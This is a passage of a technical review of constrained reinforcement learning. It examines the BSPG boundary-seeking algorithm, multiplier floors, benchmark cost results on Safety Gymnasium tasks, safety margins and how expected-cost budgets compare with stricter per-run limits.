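where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Inside the budget $\delta$ is negative, so this component raises the cost. Outside it lowers the cost, and on the boundary it is zero. The policy's parameters move along $g_r^{\perp}+\eta g_b$, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the attraction.

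The two-state example with the extra action "careful" shows what the tangential component does. With the weights on "fast" and "careful" as the two parameters, the reward is $1+1.5\,x_{\text{fast}}+0.6\,x_{\text{careful}}$ and the cost is $x_{\text{fast}}+0.25\,x_{\text{careful}}$, so the gradients are $(1.5,\,0.6)$ and $(1,\,0.25)$. The tangential component is about $(-0.053,\,0.212)$. Moving along it replaces each unit of "fast" with four units of "careful", which leaves the cost unchanged and raises the reward by 0.9 per unit of "fast" replaced.

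If the policy starts with weight 1/3 on "fast" and none on "careful", it already uses the whole budget, but its reward is only 1.5. Moving along the boundary until no weight remains on "slow" gives the optimal policy, with weight 2/15 on "fast", 4/5 on "careful" and a reward of 1.68.

In the original example, with only "slow" and "fast", there is one parameter, so the reward and cost gradients are parallel and the tangential component is always zero. Only the residual moves the policy, which therefore converges to the optimum without using any information about the reward. If the step size times $\eta$ is 0.1 and the parameter is the weight on "fast", each iteration removes a tenth of the remaining residual. After 22 iterations, less than a tenth of the initial residual is left, whether the policy started at "always slow" or "always fast".

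### The multiplier that the update implies

Collecting the terms along $g_c$ turns the update into an ordinary gradient step on reward minus weighted cost, $g_r-\lambda_t g_c$, with

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\langle g_r,g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2}+\frac{\eta\,\delta}{\|g_c\|+\varepsilon}.$$

BSPG computes this multiplier from the current gradients and residual at each update instead of learning it. In the original two-state example, the gradient ratio is 1.5, which is the optimal multiplier. With $\eta=1$ and a negligible $\varepsilon$, the implied multiplier at "always slow" is about 1.17, which is below 1.5, so the update favors more cost. At "always fast" it is about 1.83, which is above 1.5, so the update favors less cost.

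BSPG does not oscillate around the boundary in the example because the second term of $\lambda_t$ responds only to the current residual, like the proportional term in PID control. That term is zero on the boundary, where the gradient ratio supplies the required value of 1.5.

An ordinary multiplier cannot fall below zero. Fan and colleagues treat this as a drawback, since a multiplier at zero no longer draws the policy towards the boundary. But this limit also lets a policy stay strictly inside the boundary when the best policy lies there.

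### What unused budget is worth locally

Fan and colleagues also give a formula for the reward available from a policy's slack. Let $\beta$ be a fraction between 0 and 1. A step of length $\beta|\delta|/\|g_c\|$ in the direction of the cost gradient uses up the fraction $\beta$ of the slack, to first order, and changes the reward by about

$$\beta\,|\delta|\,\frac{\langle g_r,g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2}.$$

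This is a gain only if the inner product is positive. If it is negative, the same step loses reward, and the policy would do better to reduce its cost. The policy must also have slack and a non-zero cost gradient, and the step must be short enough for the gradients to stay roughly constant. At $p=1/4$ in the original example, the formula gives a gain of 1/6 from using the whole slack of 1/9, which matches the true shortfall. One step in $p$ of the prescribed length gains only about 0.157, because the cost rises less than in the linear approximation.

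With more than one parameter, the formula generally differs from the shadow price. At "always slow" in the example with "careful", it gives about 1.55 of reward per unit of budget, whereas the optimal policy would gain 2.4 by using the budget on "careful" alone. The two differ because the cost gradient is the direction in which cost rises fastest, and "fast" raises cost faster than "careful" does. Measuring the parameters in other units would change the 1.55 but not the 2.4.

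The formula also gives little evidence against methods that converge properly. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order test for a constrained optimum, require a feasible policy at which $g_r=\lambda g_c$ for some $\lambda\ge0$, with $\lambda=0$ if there is slack. Fan and colleagues contrast BSPG with PCRPO, a 2024 method whose theorem guarantees a KKT point with cost at most $d$ but leaves open whether any budget remains. At a KKT point with slack, however, the reward gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no gain from using the slack. It predicts a gain only for policies that have not reached a KKT point, for example because training ended early or the estimates were biased.

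### What the convergence theorems cover

The theorems cover an ideal version of BSPG with exact gradients and an exact residual. They assume that the parameters stay in a bounded region where both gradients change smoothly and have length at most $G$. They also assume that the residual is bounded and that the cost gradient has length at least $\mu>0$ throughout the region. The step sizes $\alpha_t$ must have an infinite sum, but their squares must have a finite sum. Steps proportional to $1/t$ meet both conditions, while steps that halve each time fail the first because their sum is finite.

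The proof follows half the squared residual. The tangential component does not affect it to first order, and the normal component always reduces it. Allowing for the curvature that a finite step ignores gives

$$\tfrac12\delta_{t+1}^2\;\le\;\tfrac12\delta_t^2-\frac{\eta\mu^2}{G+\varepsilon}\,\alpha_t\delta_t^2+C\alpha_t^2,$$

where $C$ is a constant. The last term adds up to a finite amount over all iterations, so the residual must tend to zero, from whichever side the policy started.

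For a run of fixed length $T$, Fan and colleagues use a constant step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ and pick one iteration at random. The expected squared residual at that iteration is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, so the bound on the typical residual shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$. Making that bound ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many iterations. This is a worst-case guarantee, and in the two-state example 22 iterations were enough.

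The lower limit $\mu$ excludes some of the cases where steering toward the boundary is most needed. One is the policy that gets stuck going slow in the "commute" and "work" problem. A small change in either choice alone leaves its cost at zero, so the cost gradient is zero, which makes the normal component zero too, and the policy stays where it is. The cost gradient is also zero wherever the expected cost has a smooth minimum, so the theorem cannot cover a budget equal to that minimum.

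A small step along the tangential component raises the reward unless $g_r$ and $g_c$ are parallel. If the parameters converge, the limit lies on the constraint boundary and satisfies $g_r=\lambda^*g_c$ for some number $\lambda^*$. If the limit is also a local maximum among feasible policies, then $\lambda^*$ is nonnegative and the KKT conditions hold.

A limit with parallel gradients can still be a poor policy. In the earlier problem of minimising $x_1+x_2$ over a disc, suppose the method starts from $(0.5,\,0.5)$. The reward gradient points towards the centre and the cost gradient points away from it, so the tangential component is zero. The normal component then moves the point outwards to $(1,1)$, the worst point of the disc, where the ideal method stays. A small disturbance would start it moving along the circle towards the optimum at $(-1,-1)$, but the theorem does not exclude limits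 like $(1,1)$.

Fan and colleagues state that their results do not establish convergence to the highest reward for general policy classes. They also claim neither convergence nor a bound on the number of samples for the PPO-based version of BSPG they used in their experiment.

### A budget that should stay unused

BSPG targets a cost of exactly $d$, which is correct when the conditions of the boundary theorem hold. The algorithm doesn't check those conditions, and a small change to the two-state example shows what happens when they don't hold.

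If the reward for "fast" is 1 instead of 3, "fast" earns no more than "slow", has a cost of 1, and still forces a rest. The reward becomes $1-0.5\,x_{\text{fast}}$, so the best policy is "always slow", with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. The tangential component is still zero because there is only one parameter, and the normal component is unchanged because it does not depend on the reward. BSPG therefore moves away from the best policy until the weight on "fast" is 1/3, where the reward is only 0.833.

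Increasing the budget $d$ lowers BSPG's final reward, which is $1-d/2$ for any $d$ up to 2/3. Raising $d$ from 1/3 to 2/3, for example, lowers the reward from 0.833 to 0.667.

The implied multiplier at the end point is $-0.5$, so the update gives positive weight to cost. By the theorem on limits, a negative $\lambda^*$ means that the policy is not a local maximum among feasible policies, because lowering the cost slightly would raise the reward. A negative multiplier is therefore a useful warning sign, and a program can compute the multiplier from gradients it already has.

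During training, a policy with a lot of slack can have a negative $\lambda_t$ simply because $\eta$ is large. In the original example, $\eta=6$ gives $1.5-2=-0.5$ at "always slow", although the constraint is active at the optimum. The gradient ratio alone avoids this problem, but a negative ratio still does not prove that the best policy has slack. At $(1,1)$ on the disc, the ratio is $-0.5$, yet the best point is elsewhere on the boundary.

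A positive multiplier is weaker evidence. In the two-step task where the policy goes right with the same probability $q$ at each step, BSPG moves to $q=1/2$ from any positive $q$. At that point the multiplier is 1 and the KKT conditions hold, but the reward is 3/4, compared with 1 at $q=0$.

### A floor under the multiplier

Optimisation theory offers a natural safeguard. Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, study continuous updates that keep a feasible point feasible. Their approach changes the gradient of the objective as little as possible while limiting how fast each constraint may approach its limit. For a single cost budget, the limit on the rate of change is

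$$\frac{dJ_c}{dt}\le a\,(d-J_c),$$

where $a$ is a positive constant. A policy with a lot of slack can raise its cost quickly, one on the boundary cannot raise it at all, and one outside must lower it.

For an equality constraint, the rate must match the right-hand side exactly. Allibhoy and Cortés show that their flow then reduces to Tanabe's 1980 flow, which consists of a tangential part and a correction proportional to the residual. The ideal BSPG update is the same except for how it scales the correction. BSPG therefore solves the problem with the constraint $J_c(\pi)=d$ instead of the original $J_c(\pi)\le d$.

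For the inequality, the smallest change to the reward gradient is to subtract $u\,g_c$ with

$$u=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\langle g_r,g_c\rangle+a\,\delta}{\|g_c\|^2}\right\}.$$

Up to scaling, this is BSPG's implied multiplier with a floor at zero. The policy follows the plain reward gradient unless doing so would use up the slack too quickly. Allibhoy and Cortés prove that this flow stops exactly at the KKT points, which may lie in the interior, and that the objective never gets worse while the constraints hold. Their results assume regularity conditions on the constraint gradients.

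When the reward for "fast" is 1, the floor takes effect at every feasible policy, so the policy moves to "always slow" and gets a reward of 1. When the reward for "fast" is 3, the policy still reaches the boundary. With $a=9$, it follows the plain reward gradient until the slack falls to 1/6, after which the slack shrinks exponentially.

The floor can also remove a necessary push towards the boundary. In the two-step task, suppose that going left twice earns a reward of only 1/2. At $q=0.1$, the reward gradient points towards $q=0$, although the expected reward is higher at the boundary. The table compares the two updates, using exact gradients for both.

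| Problem | Best reward in the class | BSPG | With the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state, "fast" pays 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Two-state, "fast" pays 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Two-step from $q=0.1$, left twice pays 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Two-step from $q=0.1$, left twice pays 1/2 | 5/8 | 5/8 | 1/2 |

BSPG ignores a local peak in the reward, so it does better in the last row and worse in the two rows above. The floored update never moves a feasible policy towards lower reward, which makes it the safer default when nobody knows whether the budget should bind.

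Another way to handle the inequality is to add a variable $y$ and require $J_c+y^2=d$, so that $y^2$ is the slack. An equality method such as BSPG then applies. Allibhoy and Cortés point out that this adds a variable for every constraint and creates stopping points that are not KKT points. When "fast" has reward 1, the policy with cost 1/3 and $y=0$ is one such point, and a method that starts there stays there. If the starting policy has any slack, $y$ is non-zero and the method can move away.

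Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had already applied the floored update to reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, RL-SGF, estimates the value functions from runs of the current policy and aims to return a safe policy whenever training stops. They prove that the policies stay feasible and that limit points satisfy the KKT conditions, and they give guarantees for estimates from samples. They compared RL-SGF with a primal-dual method and CPO on a small navigation task, using five random seeds. The experiment predates BSPG, so it does not show how much reward the floor gains or loses relative to two-sided attraction.

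One could also train without the cost constraint first and turn on the attraction to the boundary only if the resulting policy exceeds the budget. This checks the boundary theorem's condition directly, but it requires running an unconstrained policy, which may be acceptable in a simulator but dangerous on a real robot. With a neural network, the unconstrained run may also end at a local optimum whose cost is a poor guide to the best policy's cost.

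### The version built on PPO and its experiment

Unlike the ideal algorithm, the practical one estimates both gradients with PPO's objectives and rescales each to a length of about one before combining them. The length of the tangential component then depends only on the angle between the gradients, so a small reward gradient contributes as much as a large one at the same angle, and any noise in it is scaled up too. Rescaling preserves the sign of the gradient ratio but not its size, so the ratio no longer measures how much reward a slightly larger budget would add. The practical algorithm also caps the residual, and this cap and $\eta$ are the only settings it adds to PPO.

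The program also has to estimate the residual. A second network, the cost critic, predicts the expected future cost from each state. Fan and colleagues add the critic's average prediction at the starting states to the mean discounted cost of the recorded runs, then subtract both $d$ and the critic's average prediction over all visited states. They note that the estimate may be biased because the averages are taken over different mixtures of states.

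The bias could also create slack. Suppose the mean cost counts whole runs from their first step. In long runs of the original two-state example, many of the visits are to B, where the expected future cost is half that in A. The estimate would then be too high even with a perfect critic, and BSPG would settle at a cost of about 0.295 instead of 0.333.

Fan and colleagues used OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, to compare their method with CRPO and ESPO on SafetyPointGoal1-v0. They plotted reward and cost per episode, as well as the distance between the measured cost and the limit, which they call boundary proximity. They present the results as training curves without a table of final values, and the description of the experiment omits the number of random seeds, the cost limit and the value of $\eta$. This makes it hard to judge whether the differences between methods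 exceed the usual variation between runs.

Boundary proximity as a metric favours BSPG by design, because BSPG's update reduces exactly this distance. The metric also counts a violation the same as an equal amount of slack. BSPG's higher reward is more informative, because it suggests that CRPO and ESPO could have earned more reward on this task, at least with the settings used, by using more of their constraint budget. It does not show that the normal component was responsible, since the paper reports no run with $\eta=0$ and no run in which the attraction acts only on infeasible policies.

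The baselines include no multiplier method, so the main alternative to BSPG is untested. PID control, one such method, targets the same cost as BSPG when the multiplier is positive and can stop enforcing the constraint when it is not. Fan and colleagues also used no task in which the best policy should leave part of the budget unused. Their one additional illustration is a synthetic problem in which BSPG reaches the boundary while ESPO stays inside it, but the unconstrained maximum lies beyond the boundary, which favours BSPG.

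No independent test of BSPG seems to have appeared by early October 2026. A useful test would compare BSPG with PID control and a floored update at several budgets, including one above the cost of an unconstrained policy. If BSPG's cost kept rising with the budget while its reward fell, the failure in the two-state example would also occur in neural networks.

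## How much budget trained policies leave unused, and when a margin is worth it

Fan and colleagues saw policies settle in the feasible interior with two methods on one navigation task. Milosevic and colleagues reported final costs for C3PO and six other constrained methods on eight tasks. The mean final cost was below the budget in 33 of the 56 combinations of method and task. But results varied so much between training runs that only 19 combinations were clearly below it, and 18 of those used a barrier or a penalty.

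### Final costs on eight simulated tasks

The tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Four involve locomotion and four involve navigation. Milosevic and colleagues trained each method on each task for 10 million steps with each of five random seeds. The budget was 25 units of cost per episode.

PPO-Lagrangian is the ordinary multiplier method built on PPO, CPPO-PID adds PID control, and P2BPO is a 2024 variant of P3O that replaces the kinked penalty with a smooth one. Each cell below gives the mean final cost, then the mean final reward.

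| Method | Ant | Humanoid | CarButton | PointGoal | Tasks below 25, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3PO | 15.0 / 3,043 | 1.2 / 5,389 | 53.4 / 2.3 | 37.9 / 23.8 | 6 |
| C-TRPO | 13.2 / 3,019 | 12.2 / 5,746 | 34.0 / 1.1 | 23.3 / 19.3 | 6 |
| P3O | 21.2 / 3,122 | 4.2 / 5,492 | 40.9 / 0.2 | 17.1 / 5.7 | 6 |
| P2BPO | 32.3 / 3,269 | 1.5 / 5,293 | 125 / 6.1 | 39.6 / 25.9 | 3 |
| CPO | 25.1 / 3,106 | 16.2 / 5,569 | 33.5 / 1.1 | 28.2 / 20.4 | 3 |
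| PPO-Lagrangian | 28.9 / 3,210 | 12.7 / 5,814 | 39.2 / 0.3 | 22.5 / 9.4 | 4 |
| CPPO-PID | 26.2 / 3,205 | 20.3 / 5,877 | 23.8 / −1.2 | 21.8 / 6.1 | 5 |
| PPO without a constraint | 887 / 5,402 | 783 / 6,138 | 378 / 18.2 | 50.7 / 26.6 | 0 |

Unconstrained PPO exceeded the budget on all eight tasks, which suggests that the boundary theorem's condition holds and that the best feasible policy would use the whole budget. The evidence is weakest for PointPush, which is not shown in the table. PPO earned a reward of only 0.9 there at a cost of 42.9, while C3PO earned 4.5 at a cost of 20.2, so PPO had not found the unconstrained maximum.

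The count of 33 includes many near misses. In 22 of the 56 combinations, the mean cost was within 20% of the budget, between 20 and 30. It was below 20 in 21 combinations and above 30 in 13, so large violations were less common than large slack, but not rare.

Variation between seeds makes many of these results ambiguous. On PointPush, for example, CPO's cost was 28.9 with a reported spread of 20.0. In 30 combinations, the mean cost differed from the budget of 25 by no more than the reported spread. Of the other 26, 19 were below the budget and 7 were above it.

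C3PO, C-TRPO, P3O and P2BPO account for 18 of those 19 combinations, and CPO accounts for the other one. The two multiplier methods account for none, although they make up 16 of the 56 combinations. This fits the theory, since barriers and large penalties push a policy inwards, while a multiplier tends to move it back and forth across the budget. The comparison did not include CRPO or ESPO, the two methods that Fan and colleagues tested.

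How much of the budget a policy uses depends as much on the task as on the method. All seven constrained methods ended below the budget of 25 on Humanoid, and six of the seven ended above it on CarButton. C3PO used about 5 per cent of the budget on Humanoid and more than twice the budget on CarButton. Some of its unused budget on Humanoid may also reflect unfinished training, because its updates are designed to approach the boundary slowly.

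The researchers who ran these tests had also developed C3PO and C-TRPO. They took the other methods' settings from earlier publications without retuning them. They suspected that a missing penalty coefficient caused P2BPO's very high costs.

### Evidence from other groups

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison to test a new simulator rather than a new method. They trained seven methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, PID control, P3O and CRPO, on eight tasks with a budget of 25. Training lasted 500 million steps, 50 times as long as in the C3PO experiments. They generally used ten seeds, a number they chose after finding that uncertainty fell quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that.

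None of the seven methods was best across all tasks, so one or two examples are weak support for any general claim about what "standard" methods do.

*SteinGate* (2026) reports the opposite problem to unused budget. In its Safety Gymnasium tests, the multiplier methods stayed above the cost limit, and PCPO, a variant of CPO that projects each policy back towards the feasible set, exceeded it at times on all four tasks in that comparison. The paper promotes a competing method, so its choice of settings could also have affected the results.

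The way researchers score such tests can favour slack. Milosevic et al. and Tomilin et al. both count a result as safe only if its mean cost is below 25. CPO's result on Ant therefore fails with a cost of 25.1, while C-TRPO's passes with 13.2. A method that aimed for exactly 25 and made symmetric errors would fail about half the time, so developers have a reason to aim a little lower.

Benchmark costs also differ from the cost in the theorem. Tomilin and colleagues measure the undiscounted cost of an episode, but their formal problem limits the discounted cost. In the two-state example, "slow once, then always fast" and the memoryless policy with $p=0.4$ both use up the discounted budget exactly, but over 100 steps the first goes fast 50 times and the second about 29 times on average. A policy can therefore lie on the boundary for one cost and well away from it for the other.

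### Nearness to the boundary and reward

On Ant, methods that used more of the budget tended to get higher reward. Reward rose by about 13 per unit of cost from C-TRPO, which had the lowest cost, to P2BPO, which had the highest, and most of the other methods lay close to the line between them. At that rate, using C-TRPO's 11.8 units of slack would add about 155 units of reward, or 5 per cent of its total. This estimate is rough because it compares different methods, and the spread between C-TRPO's seeds was 149, almost as large as the estimated gain.

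On PointGoal, cost is a much weaker predictor of reward. CPPO-PID, PPO-Lagrangian and C-TRPO were almost the same distance from the budget, with costs of 21.8, 22.5 and 23.3, but their rewards were 6.1, 9.4 and 19.3.

Under the earlier formula, which splits a policy's shortfall into unused budget and inferior actions, nearly all of this difference comes from inferior actions. Suppose the robot can stand still, earning nothing at no cost. Running C-TRPO's policy in 94 per cent of episodes and standing still in the rest would then cost about 21.8 and earn about 18. CPPO-PID earned only a third of that at the same cost.

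RacecarCircle is a more extreme case. C3PO used 5.0 of the 25 units of budget and earned a reward of 25.9, while P3O used 13.1 and earned 0.9. CPPO-PID exceeded the budget at 33.3 and earned 8.1. Ranking the three by boundary proximity would put P3O and CPPO-PID above C3PO.

Even among feasible policies, a cost closer to the budget is some evidence of higher reward. Seven of the eight tasks had more than one method with a mean cost below 25. In five of these seven, the feasible method with the highest reward was also the closest to the budget. If cost and reward were unrelated, one would expect this in only one or two tasks. But some of the differences in cost were tiny. On HalfCheetah, for example, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 23.2 and CPO's was 23.1.

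The two exceptions were PointPush and Hopper. On Hopper, C3PO earned the most reward of the five methods with costs below 25, despite having the lowest cost, 9.9. Better training could also produce both higher reward and fuller use of the budget, so the pattern in the other tasks does not prove that moving a given policy's cost closer to 25 would improve its reward.

### What a margin costs

The slack described so far is accidental, but one can also leave slack deliberately by training with a budget of $d-m$, where $m$ is the safety margin. The multiplier gives the reward lost per unit of margin. In the original two-state example it is 1.5, so a margin of 0.05 lowers the best reward by 0.075, or 5 per cent of the optimal reward of 1.5.

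Larger margins can lose more reward per unit of margin. With the extra action "careful" and a budget of 1/3, the multiplier is 0.96, so a margin of 0.05 lowers the optimal reward by 0.048. A margin of 0.1 lowers it by 0.12, two and a half times as much, because it takes the budget below 1/4, where each unit of budget adds 2.4 to the reward. The optimal reward is a concave function of the budget, so an estimate based on the multiplier at $d$ can be lower than the reward lost to a large margin, but never higher.

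With neural networks, the multiplier may be a poor estimate of how much the reward changes with the budget. Training with two or three different budgets and comparing the final rewards is more direct, though it requires enough seeds to distinguish the effect from random variation.

#### Errors in the measured cost

The usual reason for a margin is that programs have to estimate costs. In the two-state example, the discounted cost of a single run under the optimal memoryless policy has a standard deviation of about 0.225. The average over 100 runs therefore has a standard error of about 0.0225. If a program adjusts the policy until this average equals the budget, the true cost will exceed the budget about half the time.

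How large the margin should be depends on how harmful it is to exceed the budget. Let $\lambda$ be the multiplier and suppose that each unit of true cost above the budget does as much harm as losing $K$ units of reward. A slightly larger margin always costs $\lambda$ per unit, but it prevents harm only when the true cost would otherwise be too high. The best margin therefore satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{true cost exceeds } d)=\frac{\lambda}{K}.$$

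With $\lambda=1.5$ and $K=30$, the best margin leaves a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the budget. If the errors are roughly normal, this margin is 1.64 standard errors, or about 0.037 with 100 runs, and it lowers the reward by about 0.055. With 10,000 runs, the margin and the lost reward are both ten times smaller, so doing more runs is an alternative to a larger margin.

If errors are symmetric, a margin is worthwhile only when $K$ is more than twice $\lambda$. Aiming directly at the budget may be better when going slightly over it does little harm, as with a soft target for average energy use.

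The calculation assumes that estimates are right on average. But choosing among many policies favors those whose cost has been underestimated, since they look feasible and often earn a high reward. Measuring the chosen policy again with new runs removes this bias.

#### Learning from recorded data

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to learn from behaviour inside the boundary. Its method trains a sequence model only on recorded runs. The model predicts each action from what happened earlier in the run and from the reward and cost still to come. To use the model, one enters a target reward and the cost budget.

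Recorded runs with costs close to the budget may be rare. A model trained for a budget of 25 only on runs that cost about 25 would have little data, and small errors could take it over the limit. Su and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified driving task that rewards speed but penalises speeds above 10. A model trained only on runs at a speed of 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit.

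Their method discards every run that exceeds the budget and relabels the others. For example, if the budget is 25 and a run costs 10, the method adds 15 to the run's remaining-cost label at every step. The label then starts at 25, as it will when the model is in use. The model therefore trains on every feasible run as an example of acting under the full budget, even if the run used little of it.

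The resulting policies met their limits in 35 of 38 tasks. A policy inside the boundary may be the best one a model can learn reliably from limited data. This is consistent with the boundary theorem, which concerns the best policy when costs are known.

### Guarantees of strict feasibility

Theorists distinguish relaxed feasibility, which allows a violation of up to $\varepsilon$, from strict feasibility, which allows none. Algorithms usually achieve strict feasibility with a safety margin, whose size depends on how much slack the safest policy has.

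Suppose some policy has slack $\zeta$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Mixing the optimal policy with this safer one, with weight $\Delta/\zeta$ on the safer policy, saves $\Delta$ units of cost and loses at most $\Delta/\zeta$ in reward. In the two-state example, "always slow" has slack 1/3, so saving 0.05 requires a weight of 0.15. "Always slow" earns 0.5 less than the optimum, so the loss is $0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.075$, as before.

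To lose at most $\varepsilon$ in reward, the margin can therefore be about $\varepsilon\zeta$ in the worst case. The program must estimate costs more precisely than that, or errors could use up the margin, so the number of samples grows like $1/(\varepsilon\zeta)^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, prove rates of this form for long-run averages:

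$$\text{relaxed: }\;\frac{SA(B+H)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{strict: }\;\frac{SA(B+H)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. $B$ bounds the expected time before the process reaches the states that it will keep revisiting, and $H$ bounds how much the starting state can affect total reward or cost. If the safest policy has slack 0.1, strict feasibility takes about 100 times as many samples.

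They also prove lower bounds showing that the factor $1/\zeta^2$ is unavoidable in the worst case. The upper bounds assume a simulator that can produce a sample for any state and action, known bounds on $B$, $H$ and $\zeta$, and a condition on the variance of future rewards and costs. The strict algorithm tightens the constraint by only $\varepsilon\zeta/32$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\zeta=0.1$, that is about 0.00003, far less than the margins practitioners normally consider. This small margin is enough because the theorem also requires a sufficiently large number of samples.

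Bai and colleagues studied the discounted problem in 2021. Their algorithm, which also uses a simulator, tightens each constraint and needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to find a nearly optimal policy with no violation. They give $1/\varepsilon^5$ as the best earlier rate. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, these rates give 100 and 100,000, ignoring all other factors.

#### Feasibility during learning

These guarantees apply to the policy returned at the end of training. Milosevic and colleagues call this goal safe convergence and distinguish it from safe exploration, which requires every policy used during training to be feasible. Safe convergence is enough when training takes place in a simulator.

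Safe exploration usually starts from a policy already known to have slack. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study a method that chooses at random before each episode between this baseline and a new policy whose cost is uncertain. If $w$ is an upper bound on the new policy's cost and $b$ is the baseline's cost, the method uses the baseline with probability

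$$\frac{w-d}{w-b}$$

whenever $w$ exceeds the budget. In the two-state example, suppose that the new policy is "always fast", with $w=2/3$. If the baseline is "always slow", it has to run in half of all episodes. If the baseline instead has a cost of 0.3, it has to run in ten out of eleven. A baseline with little slack leaves little room to try anything else, so learning is slow.

Their algorithm first searches for a safer baseline, without breaking the constraint, and then uses it to look for high reward. Let $m$ be the slack of the known baseline and $\rho$ the largest slack that any policy can achieve. Over $T$ episodes, the total shortfall against the best feasible policy is at most about

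$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho}+\frac{1}{m\rho},$$

ignoring logarithms and other properties of the problem. Using the original baseline throughout gives a bound of about $\sqrt T/m$. With a million episodes, $m=0.01$ and $\rho=0.5$, the two bounds are 2,200 and 100,000. Zuo and Stradi also prove a matching lower bound. Their results cover finite problems with episodes of fixed length, and allow the objective to change arbitrarily between episodes.

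*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for problems with several objectives. Every policy used during learning is feasible with high probability, and after $T$ episodes the returned policy's shortfall is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. The basic algorithm needs to know a strictly safe policy and its costs. If the costs are unknown, an extension estimates them cautiously without violating the constraints. If the policy is also unknown, the extension violates the constraints by a total amount that does not grow with $T$.

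In all of these results, "zero violation" refers to expected cost. In the example with "always slow" as the baseline, half of the episodes cost twice the budget, but the guarantee still holds because the expectation averages over the random choice made before each episode. The algorithm from Wei and colleagues also returns a mixture, from which a single policy is drawn and followed forever, so some of the drawn policies may be infeasible on their own.

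### What an expected-cost budget permits

On Ant, C-TRPO's final policy had a cost of 13.2 and a reward of 3,019, while unconstrained PPO's had a cost of 887 and a reward of 5,402. If we ran the PPO policy in one of every 74 episodes, chosen at random, and C-TRPO's policy in the rest, the expected cost would be almost exactly the budget of 25 and the expected reward would rise by about 32. By the standard of the constrained problem, this mixture is feasible and better than C-TRPO's policy, although about 1 per cent of episodes would have a cost around 35 times the budget.

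A policy can behave like such a mixture without anyone intending it, because any change that raises expected reward while keeping expected cost within the budget counts as an improvement, even if it adds rare episodes with extreme costs. A designer who sets a budget of 25 as a ceiling that the robot should rarely approach has therefore specified a different problem from the one they meant. By the boundary theorem, the best policy normally uses the entire budget.

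Discounting also lets a policy concentrate its cost late in an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a unit of cost at step 500 counts about 0.0066 times as much as a unit at the start. A policy could therefore incur about 150 times as much cost at step 500 for the same share of the budget. If late accidents are as bad as early ones, an undiscounted budget over a fixed period reflects their harm better.

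An expected budget suits costs that can reasonably offset each other. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) gives fuel and total exposure as examples, and contrasts them with limits on joint torque or the force of a walking robot's footsteps. Staying well below such a limit for an hour does not make it acceptable to exceed it later.

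They propose constraining survival instead. At every step, the model continues with a probability that falls as the violation grows, and rewards count only while it continues. The constraint sets a minimum probability of surviving until a random end time. It penalises any violation immediately, but barely distinguishes between severe and very severe failures. Suppose that 1 per cent of runs accumulate a cost of 10 and the rest accumulate none, and that each unit of cost reduces the chance of survival by a factor of $e$. Raising the cost of those runs to 1,000 leaves the overall survival probability at about 99 per cent, but raises the expected cost from 0.1 to 10. They prove that the survival probability can stay the same while the expected cost grows without limit.

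### Stricter requirements

A smaller budget, a limit on the share of bad runs and a limit on every action all make a policy more cautious, but they lead to different behaviour. The table compares them in the two-state example. For the first two requirements, which limit expected cost, it shows the best memoryless policy.

| Requirement | Policy | Reward | Expected cost | Runs that cost more than 1/3 |
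|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 1/3 | fast with probability 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.333 | 40% |
| Expected cost at most 0.283 | fast with probability 0.33 | 1.425 | 0.283 | 33% |
| At most 20% of runs cost more than 1/3 | fast first in 20% of runs, then always fast | 1.6 | 0.4 | 20% |
| No run costs more than 1/3 | slow once, then always fast | 1.5 | 0.333 | 0% |
| No action has a cost | always slow | 1 | 0 | 0% |

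Tightening the average budget is a poor way to prevent high-cost runs here. The margin of 0.05 reduces their share only from 40 to 33 per cent, while "slow once, then always fast" eliminates them without losing any reward. Limiting the share of high-cost runs directly controls their frequency better, but it can raise the expected cost above the original budget, so a designer who cares about both needs both constraints.

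Requiring every run to stay within budget sometimes lowers the best achievable reward. With a budget of 0.4 instead of 1/3, the best policy under the expected-cost constraint earns 1.6. If no run's cost may exceed 0.4, every run must still start with "slow", because one early "fast" already incurs a cost of 1/2. The best reward is then 1.5, which is 0.1 lower than under the expected-cost constraint.

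A "per-step limit" can apply either to the expected cost at a particular step, as in the version Li and colleagues study, or to the cost of every action taken, which is stricter. Under the first meaning, a limit of 0.2 on the first step of the two-state example would allow "fast" in a fifth of all runs. The last row of the table uses the stricter meaning.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) derives a limit on individual actions from a cumulative budget. Before each action, a program sets the limit by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left. It lowers the limit in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the proposed action's cost would exceed the limit, the program replaces it with a safer action. The guarantee requires an accurate cost estimate for each action and a replacement that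 always meets the current limit.

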